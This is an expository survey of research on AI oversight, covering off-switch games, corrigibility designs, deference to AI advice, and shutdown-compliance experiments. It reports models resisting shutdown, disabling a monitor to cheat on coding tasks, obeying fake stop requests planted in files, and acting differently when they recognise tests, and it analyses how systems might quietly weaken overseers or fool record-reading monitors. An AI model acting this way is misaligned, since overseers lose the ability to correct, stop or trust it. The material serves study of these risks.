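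In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) look for the best limits to place on an AI when nobody knows whether it is aligned. In their model, a treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and an untreated patient counts as 0. A hospital knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. The AI can learn more from other data, such as scans or genetic tests. It is either fully aligned or tries to do as much harm as it can. The hospital can restrict the data the AI sees and fix the number of patients it treats, which is easier to audit than whether it chose the right ones.

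Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit. Without the AI, the hospital should treat nobody, since treating everyone would harm more people than it helped. If it gives the AI all the data and tells it to treat 400 patients, an aligned AI helps 400 and a hostile one harms 400. A cautious hospital might give the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. It would value this arrangement at

5/8 · (−400) + 3/8 · 400 = −100,

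so it would do better without the AI. Lowering the number of treatments doesn't solve the problem, because every patient it removes from the worst case also disappears from the best case.

Restricting the data can solve it. Suppose the hospital withholds enough that at least a third of any set of patients the AI can pick out would benefit, and lets it treat 150. At best, an aligned AI still helps all 150. A hostile one can do no worse than help 50 and harm 100, for a total of −50. The hospital now values the arrangement at

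5/8 · (−50) + 3/8 · 150 = +25.

No restriction does better for a hospital this cautious than letting the AI see data that identify patients who will clearly benefit from the treatment, but not data that identify those it would clearly harm. An aligned AI needs only the first kind of data to choose whom to treat, and a hostile AI would use the second kind to find victims. In a group where most patients benefit, the default is to treat everyone, so the restriction is reversed, and the AI may see who would clearly be harmed but not who has most to lose from missing the treatment.

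Fudenberg and Liang also find that the hospital should rely on the AI most in groups where about half the patients benefit. In their example with three age groups, as the hospital becomes more cautious, it stops using the AI first for the group where 1/10 of patients benefit, then for the group where 7/10 do, and last for the group where 4/9 do. If only a tenth of patients benefit, restricting the data offers little protection, because even patients chosen at random would mostly be harmed.

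Most misaligned systems would probably be less hostile than the one in this model. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, did not have the goal of bankrupting its owner. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and learning from repeated decisions to future work. But the model may be too optimistic in assuming that the hospital knows how much the data could reveal, since a superhuman system might find patterns in scans or appointment times that nobody knew were there. It also assumes that the system cannot get other data or exceed its quota. The restrictions therefore look most useful for systems whose data access and actions people already control.

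### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

People who keep the final decision still have to choose how much weight to give a system's advice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses preemptionism, a view the philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended for human experts. On this view, a reliable authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. The main argument is that if a system is right more often than you are, mixing your opinion with its verdict will tend to make you less accurate than accepting the verdict alone.

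Suppose a person answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the system answers 95 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23 per cent of questions, and the system is right about 83 per cent of those. A person who knew nothing else should side with the system whenever they disagree.

Lange raises three objections. The system may have missed something the user knows, but its past success may lead her to assume it has taken this into account. People who get most of their information through AI may be unable to tell when it misleads them, because it rarely shows the hesitation or inconsistency that exposes a misleading human expert. A doctor who sets aside her own reasons and accepts an unexplained diagnosis no longer understands why she believes it.

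He proposes that people treat the verdict as a strong reason and weigh it with their other evidence. In practice, this means deferring by default, except when:

- the question is outside the field in which people have tested the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- an equally reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

With these rules, the two views differ less than their names suggest. If both answers seem equally likely beforehand, a verdict from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time favours its answer by 19 to 1. A person who is ordinarily right 80 per cent of the time has odds of only 4 to 1 for hers, so she should defer. But if she knows that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, her evidence may be much stronger than 19 to 1, and she should then overrule the system. Her own reasons therefore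 still count, as Lange argues, but they should rarely outweigh the system's verdict, as preemptionists argue. The figure of 95 per cent is also only an average, and a system can be much less reliable on some kinds of case, as KataGo, superb on average, was when judging rings of stones.

Recognising the exceptions is harder, and evidence from medicine suggests that people both reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

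In another experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The drop may be smaller in practice, because real systems make far fewer mistakes and no patient depended on the answers in the experiment.

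People and AI have done better together on narrower tasks. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. Sánchez offers the untested hypothesis that AI helps more when it points to something a doctor can quickly inspect than when checking its answer takes as much reasoning as finding one. This fits AI's lead in mathematics.

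Lange's exceptions also require somebody to measure reliability across many cases, because each user sees too few to judge it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers later checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms.

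### Losing the skill to judge

A person who always defers may eventually be unable to tell when she shouldn't. Lange thinks his approach would reduce this danger because users would have to keep looking for exceptions. That may help, but if exceptions are rare, users will get little practice at deciding for themselves.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The fall is large, but the study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients might explain some of it.

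A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, but after they stopped using it, their rate was not significantly different from their starting level.

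Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, close to the Polish figure.

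Even a temporary loss of skill matters if a system fails without warning. Losing skill also distorts the decision to delegate. In the example where a misaligned system causes a loss of 10, suppose that years of deferring raise the person's error rate from 20 to 30 per cent. The highest acceptable chance of misalignment then rises from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, although the system is no safer. Each decision to defer can be reasonable even though together they make it harder to stop. To avoid this, an organisation has to count the loss of skill against delegating from the start.

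Sánchez proposes testing whether regular checks of doctors' unaided performance would be a useful safety measure. A hospital could have its doctors do some procedures without AI and compare the results over time. The doctors would miss a few growths, or a second doctor would have to spend time checking with AI afterwards. But practice can preserve only skills that people already have. For work that no human has done well, such as redesigning an immune system, people would have to rely on other checks and on being able to stop a system that knows more than they do.

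## Would it accept correction from people who know less?

People can stop a system that knows more than they do only if it lets them. Most goals are easier to reach if the system keeps running, so a very capable system might disable its off switch or persuade its operators not to use it, unless it is corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist correction or shutdown.

Simple rules often fail to make a system accept correction. In an example from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a robot's route to its target crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere blocks these requests. If the robot's only goal is to reach the target, it ignores the requests. If its designers forbid that, it makes a detour to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it loops back to the tile to trigger more requests. They could penalise each of these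 behaviours, but a more capable robot may find others they didn't think of.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that would have its own reason to leave the switch alone. The robot is considering an action that has some value, U, to a human. It wants U to be as high as possible but is uncertain what U is. The human knows U but cannot fully explain her preferences to the robot. The robot has three options:

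- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth E[U], the average value it expects.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

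Suppose the robot thinks U is +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the human stops every harmful action and allows every good one. So the robot should defer to her even though it is 90 per cent sure she will approve.

This works only because the robot can learn something about U from her decision. If only lightning could switch it off, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed.

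### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 · (1 − e) − 0.5 · e = 0.9 − 1.4e.

Waiting is worth more than the 0.4 expected from acting as long as e, the person's error rate, is below 0.5/1.4, or about 36 per cent. If the robot's confidence that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting is worth 0.94 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.04e, so the limit falls to about 5 per cent. The robot would therefore consult a person who is right nine times out of ten in the first case but not in the second.

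Sometimes a robot should act without waiting for human approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a superintelligence might see all of us as toddlers. The robot decides whether to wait using only its own beliefs, so it has the same incentive to act when its confidence is misplaced. The Go program KataGo, for example, estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent in games it was about to lose. Suppose an action is worth 1 if it goes well, −5 if it does harm and 0 if the human stops it. The true chance of harm is 10 per cent, but the robot puts it at 1 per cent, and the human judges wrongly 10 per cent of the time. The robot will act, for an average value of 0.4, although waiting would have been worth 0.76.

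Higher stakes make the robot more willing to wait, but only if it recognises how bad the harm could be. If the possible loss were 50 instead of 5, the robot with 99 per cent confidence would defer to anyone who was wrong less than about 34 per cent of the time.

It also matters which mistakes the human makes. The model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones. At 90 per cent confidence, the robot gains by waiting if

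0.5 · (share of harmful actions she stops) > 0.9 · (share of good actions she stops).

If she catches only half of the harmful actions, she can wrongly stop at most 28 per cent of the good ones. If she approves everything because she doesn't understand the proposals, the robot loses nothing by asking her, but her approval doesn't protect anyone. So a system that accepts correction can still be dangerous if people can't tell when to correct it.

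Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. In one version of their formula, the human wrongly stops the +1 action 27 per cent of the time but allows the −5 action less than 1 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 0.65 to the first robot, still well above 0.4. The assumption is more plausible for a passenger who can see a lorry coming than for an engineer faced with a plan too long to read.

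Designers could make the robot more willing to wait by making it less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot also loses its incentive to wait as it becomes certain, so one that keeps learning about people may need them less and less. It might even disable its off switch, learn what people want in some other way, and then decide what to do.

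### Private information

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can do better than one that obeys literally. But that advantage can disappear if the robot has a poor model of what people care about. They concluded that robots should sometimes disobey but should err on the side of obedience.

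A robot can be wrong to defer to a human even if she reasons perfectly, because it may know things she does not. Garber and colleagues studied this case and found that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to defer, as Nayebi notes in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025).

An invented example shows how. A system wants to reroute power on a grid. It has sensor data that support the plan either strongly or weakly, and the engineer has an alarm that may or may not be ringing. Neither can see what the other sees. The four combinations are equally likely, and the plan has these values:

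| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong data | +3 | +1 |
| Weak data | +1 | −3 |

If the system always asks, the engineer can't tell whether its data are strong. When the alarm rings, the plan is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and the average result is 1. If the system acts at once on strong data and asks only when the data are weak, the average rises to 1.25. So the system does best by sometimes acting without asking her, even though it shares her goals and she makes no mistakes.

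Without the alarm, she would have no reason to refuse a plan that the system proposed only when its data were strong, so the system would lose nothing by asking her. The alarm makes her better informed but gives the system a reason not to ask. The problem would disappear if she could check the system's data. That may be impossible with a superhuman system, whose evidence might take years to understand.

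In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who first tells a machine some of her preferences, for instance by comparing risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The machine uses her answers to estimate whether she would like a new recipe, then decides whether to ask her. They proved that if she sometimes errs, a machine with no uncertainty about her preferences should never defer to her. If asking has any downside, such a machine shouldn't defer even to a perfectly rational human.

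In 1,000 simulated cases, machines that kept only a single best estimate of a person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred to that person. This follows from the proof, so it is weak evidence of how real networks behave. But it does show that designers who want a system to defer for this reason must build it to track its own uncertainty.

### Designs that do not depend on uncertainty

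In all these games, the system is already trying to do what people want. Hudson calls building such a system a difficult open problem. Other researchers have looked for ways to make a system accept correction even if its goal is wrong.

Nayebi's system has five separate values, ranked in this order: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule. In a single-step version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that such a system always waits for approval, regardless of what each side knows or how often the human errs. The result will also be good for people on average if shutting down is safe and the human stops every plan that looks worse than shutdown on the evidence she has.

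The single-step result is not surprising, because the system gets its largest reward for waiting. Long tasks are harder, and for these Nayebi gives a limit on the chance that the system will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible, assuming it has learned the five values with only small errors. But the theorem applies only if the system gives each step less than a ninth of the weight of the step before. Otherwise it might break a rule now to score better on the rules later. Even then, the formula multiplies the system's errors by more than 400 million over ten steps, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a system that runs a power grid for a year.

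Nayebi also shows that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary system, such as one that a hacker has altered, will ever break the rules. People can check whether it breaks them within a limited number of steps, but a dangerous system might first break them later.

Hudson's method, the corrigibility transformation, changes how designers reward a system. In the grid example, suppose the direct route to the target is worth 10 if the robot ignores shutdown requests, but only 6 if it accepts them, because it may never arrive. Pressing the button first is worth 9, because the detour takes time. The designers first let the robot refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to press the button. They then reward each choice by the value the robot predicts if it refuses all requests, and add a small bonus for accepting them. The direct route is now rewarded with 10 if the robot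 refuses requests and slightly more if it accepts them, so the robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

The robot gets this reward when it chooses an action, before it acts, so it gains nothing by staying switched on. Hudson proves that the method works for almost any goal that doesn't directly value the system's own survival. The changed system accepts corrections through official channels and performs as well as the original until one arrives. The proof assumes that every other way of blocking corrections leaves the system at least slightly worse off, and that the system's actions have the same effects whatever its goal.

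Hudson also tried the method on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. He gave the models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed that they intended to cheat. Models that could disable the monitor did so 73 per cent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 per cent of the time with the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases. The models may just have followed their instructions, so this doesn't show that training would produce the same behaviour.

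The cheating illustrates the method's main weakness, which is that it makes a system accept correction without giving it a better goal or a reason to tell people that something is wrong. Hudson acknowledges that a system may do great damage before anyone tries to correct it.

**Incomplete preferences.** The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, a system that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent people from pressing it. He therefore proposes a system that prefers one outcome to another only if it would run for the same length of time in both. It would try to do its job well in a run of one hour and in a run of ten, but would not prefer either length, so it would have no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown.

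Thornley and colleagues have trained small programs to behave this way in grid games. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the programs give up too much for safety. In one game, a program can collect one coin in two moves, or press a button that gives it three more moves and lets it collect a second coin. An ordinary program learns to press the button. Thornley's kind of program chooses at random between the shorter and longer games, and would still do so if the longer one contained a thousand coins. A useful assistant often has good reason to extend its running time, for example by charging its battery before a long job.

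Hudson's more worrying objection is that such a system may prepare for a tiny chance of staying on after people have told it to shut down, because it plans for each length of time it might run as if that length were certain.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that developers train a system to have no goal except being corrigible, or open to correction. Other goals can give a system reasons to weaken its corrigibility. A system without them would help people find its flaws, including any flaw in its corrigibility. Harms hoped that a system that started out nearly corrigible would therefore become more so as people corrected it.

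The idea is appealing, but Harms offered no proof that it would work. It assumes that training can get close enough to corrigibility, and that a system with a slightly wrong version of it would still help people fix the error. A system might instead learn to make people feel in control. And if it has no values of its own, whether it does good or harm depends on the people it serves.

### How hard is the problem?

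Thorstad doubts that the problem of AI systems resisting shutdown is serious enough to justify expensive solutions. He asks whether a system would resist shutdown if staying on would cause an existential catastrophe. Staying on helps a system achieve most goals, but this doesn't show that it would resist in that case, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have.

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of asking a system to stop. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and a system that cares about people's wishes would take it into account. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. Thorstad grants that systems may not always do what people want, but he thinks this falls far short of showing that a system would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told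 it to stop.

Thorstad rejects another proof, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, that trained systems are likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations. The proof assumes that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. He replies that current models generalise better than this assumption implies. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes would probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it had never come across one.

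Thorstad is right that these arguments need premises about what a system would value, but his reply needs such premises too. It assumes the system cares about people's wishes and treats their requests as good evidence. In the off-switch game, a system can care only about a person's welfare and still ignore her, if it is 99 per cent sure it is right and thinks she is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Thorstad's dog differs from such a system because it does not believe it understands the situation far better than he does.

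A well-meaning system could also weaken human control without openly resisting it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a system that is certain of both its goal and its ability to pursue it. If the goal is human welfare, the system has no reason to kill people, but it may still gain by ensuring that the few people who can overrule it never do, for example by influencing them or making itself indispensable. If the goal counts everyone's welfare equally, harming ten overseers out of eight billion people hardly affects the total. Clark notes that the argument does not apply if the system values being corrected or has Thornley's incomplete preferences, and that nobody knows how many real systems are as certain as the argument assumes.

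### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. The constitution asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values or false beliefs without knowing it. Anthropic acknowledges that resisting correction may sometimes be right, and that a model that never resists will get those cases wrong. It accepts those errors because nobody can yet verify which models deserve to be trusted. Anthropic wants people to be able to trust Claude based on the evidence they have, even if Claude has evidence they lack.

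The off-switch example shows how this argument can work. A robot is 99 per cent sure its action is good, and a human errs 10 per cent of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, deferring lowers the average result from 0.94 to about 0.89. If the action is in fact harmful 10 per cent of the time, deferring raises the result from 0.4 to 0.76. The possible gain is almost seven times the possible loss, so people should want the robot to defer unless they are at least 87 per cent sure that its confidence is justified. The robot can't settle this by reporting that it is confident, because it would report the same confidence in both cases.

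The argument also implies that systems could have more freedom once people can check their judgement and motives. The robot's calculation alone would not lead it to accept such a rule, so Anthropic must rely on Claude caring about oversight for its own sake or agreeing with the reasons for it. Whether training reliably produces that commitment is an open question.

The main objection is that an obedient system serves whoever commands it. If a dictator controls the off switch and the training process, a system that accepts correction may be more dangerous than one that resists it. Hudson admits that people could use the channels for correcting a system to make it serve private interests, and suggests rules about who may use those channels and for what.

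Anthropic distinguishes accepting correction from obeying every order. Its constitution allows Claude to disagree openly and refuse tasks it finds wrong, and forbids it to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Claude should not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid being retrained or shut down. The distinction is sensible because a system that refuses to help usually does less harm than one that fights retraining or shutdown because of a mistake.

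A system's refusals give less protection against somebody who controls its training, because that person could train them away. A system that resisted bad overseers would have to decide for itself who they were, and it could be wrong about that too. A system that accepts correction is therefore less dangerous, but it leaves people dependent on whoever has the authority to correct it.

### What current models do

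Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether today's models stop when told to. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

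Clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they added that this instruction took priority over all others. In a separate 2025 study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more. That is reassuring about the models' motives, but an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

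A larger study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents at work. It tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points, making 63,000 tests in all. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 consist of programming and computer tasks, and SWE-chat contains real conversations with software developers. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

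The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of these failures, because in 61 per cent of the SWE-chat failures the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine.

In a smaller set of tests, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the models read while working. The correct response to these requests was to keep working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

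| Model | Ignored real requests, with signature check | Ignored real requests, without it | Obeyed fake requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, the models that most often obeyed real requests also tended to obey fake ones. A system that can't tell them apart is either easy to sabotage, because it stops for anyone, or hard to stop, because it distrusts every request. The signature check helped most models a great deal, which suggests that ordinary computer security is part of the solution.

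Some models said they hadn't stopped because the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 received an explicit instruction to stop in a warning about its computing budget, but treated the warning as a reason to hurry. Biyani and colleagues point out that such explanations don't prove what caused the behaviour. Many models gave no explanation. In 77 per cent of failures in the tests without the signature check, the model neither stopped nor refused, and usually just kept working. Operators who watched only for open refusals would have missed these cases.

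The tests used recorded work, and on the two benchmarks the researchers did not carry out the models' commands, so the tests measured what the models chose to do, not whether they could have prevented a shutdown. The requests also gave the models little reason to think the operator was making a serious mistake. A superhuman system might often have such a reason, or wrongly believe it did, which is when it has the least incentive to defer in the off-switch game.

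## What evidence could show that such a system is safe enough?

When Biyani and colleagues sent Claude Fable 5 about 3,000 signed requests to stop on Terminal-Bench, it ignored 0.0 per cent of them. That may be good enough for a coding assistant. But even a perfect score in 3,000 tests can't rule out a failure rate just below one in 1,000, which is far too high for a system that could cause a disaster by failing once.

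### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is about 5 per cent. So testers who see no failures in n tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million tests without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million tests in total.

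A 95 per cent confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean that a system with a clean record has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. A developer who tests many unsafe systems should expect a few of them to pass.

Running millions of tests is easier with software than with aircraft. If each test takes an hour, 10,000 copies of a system can finish 3 million tests in 300 hours. But a person who needed ten minutes to mark each result would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work, so developers leave much of the marking to other AI models.

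Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. If people give a system ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day, and the harm those failures can do depends on how much the system can affect. The standard for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show that a system meets that standard, testers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours without such a failure.

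The tests must also be independent. The 3,000 requests to Claude Fable 5 were not, because they came from only 50 tasks. If a model that stops once during a task always stops during that task, Biyani and colleagues effectively ran only 50 tests, and a perfect score would show only that the failure rate was below about 6 per cent.

### Where clean tests mislead

The formula holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose one in 10,000 real tasks is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the system always fails at that kind. The true failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, however many tests the system passes. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones came from a similar gap in its training.

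A system can also keep its abilities in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents could still navigate after their surroundings changed, but headed for something that had only appeared alongside the reward in training. Testing only their abilities would not have revealed the problem.

The formula assumes, too, that somebody notices every failure. If checkers notice only a share d of them, n clean tests show that the failure rate is below about

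3 / (n · d).

A checker who notices half of all failures needs twice as many tests as one who notices them all. If she can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, no number of tests will reveal it.

Some errors are invisible to anyone who looks only at the finished work. For example, Li and colleagues point out that a reference in a scientific paper looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. About one in 277 biomedical papers published early in 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and the error became known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

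Li and colleagues give a simple proof of this. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the records must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. Someone has to bring in information from outside the records, for example by searching for the cited paper.

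The argument also applies to deception. A system that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested can leave the same record as one that shares its makers' goals.

### Systems that recognise tests

Anthropic looks for signs in its models' internal activity and writing that they suspect they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading internal states examines transcripts of simulated scenarios, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model appears to have treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score in 32 per cent of transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 43 per cent.

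These figures don't show that the models behaved better because they suspected a test, since a model might point out that a scenario looks artificial without acting any differently. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the scenarios it believes are real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43 per cent of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.57 per cent of them, which is fairly close to the true rate. But the most dangerous situations are also the hardest to imitate. If the model recognises 99.9 per cent of the tests that offer it a chance to seize power, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.001 per cent of those tests and will underestimate the true rate a thousandfold.

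A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. The Anthropic models that broke into real companies in 2026 thought their targets were simulated. Anthropic therefore asks Claude, in its constitution, to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real.

Developers can measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal activity that accompanies the suspicion and running the test again. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The method is promising, but it can miss signs of suspicion that researchers haven't identified.

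### Two checkers with the same blind spots

People who check a superhuman system's work will need tools, and the tools will make mistakes too. Suppose a person misses 10 per cent of faults and a tool misses 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 2 per cent of faults will get past both. But if the tool misses every fault the person misses, 10 per cent will get past both, the same as without the tool.

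Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an unreliable AI can still make a laboratory safer. Other researchers had called AI models unsafe for laboratory work because the models identified fewer than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour replies that if a researcher notices 80 per cent of hazards and an AI notices 70 per cent, only 6 per cent will escape both. This figure is 20 per cent multiplied by 30 per cent, which assumes that the misses are independent. If the AI missed every hazard that the researcher missed, 20 per cent would escape both. An AI doesn't get tired at night, so some of its errors will differ from a person's, but Radpour acknowledges that the errors become correlated when people defer to the AI uncritically.

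The best recent measurements come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. On each question, they compared the most common answer from three people with the answers of two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

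The people were right on 62.5 per cent of questions and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. Both were wrong on 22 per cent, compared with the roughly 13 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if errors are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often. φ was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between the two models.

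If one checker misses a share a of faults and the other misses a share b, the share that both miss is

a · b + φ · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b)).

The table applies this to the person who misses 10 per cent and the tool that misses 20 per cent.

| Overlap of misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance (φ = 0) | 2.0% |
| The same as between people and models (φ = 0.41) | 6.9% |
| The same as between the two models (φ = 0.60) | 9.2% |
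| The tool misses everything the person misses (φ = 0.67) | 10.0% |

The correlations come from other tasks, where errors were much more common, so the middle rows are only illustrations. Still, they suggest that a second AI model may be a much weaker check on the first than its accuracy implies, and that people can help catch errors even when they are no more accurate than the AI.

### Reviewing with AI help

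Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance helped people find errors. In one method, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Questions | Help | People's accuracy without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Suggested answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
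| All | Smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | Suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Those Gemini got wrong | Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans by AI agents | Suggested answers | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Unsafe plans by AI agents | Smaller questions | 89.7% | 84.9% |

With suggested answers, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. The share of questions that both they and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22 to about 28 per cent. People did better on the questions Sonnet got right, but that is of little use to someone whose job is to catch its mistakes.

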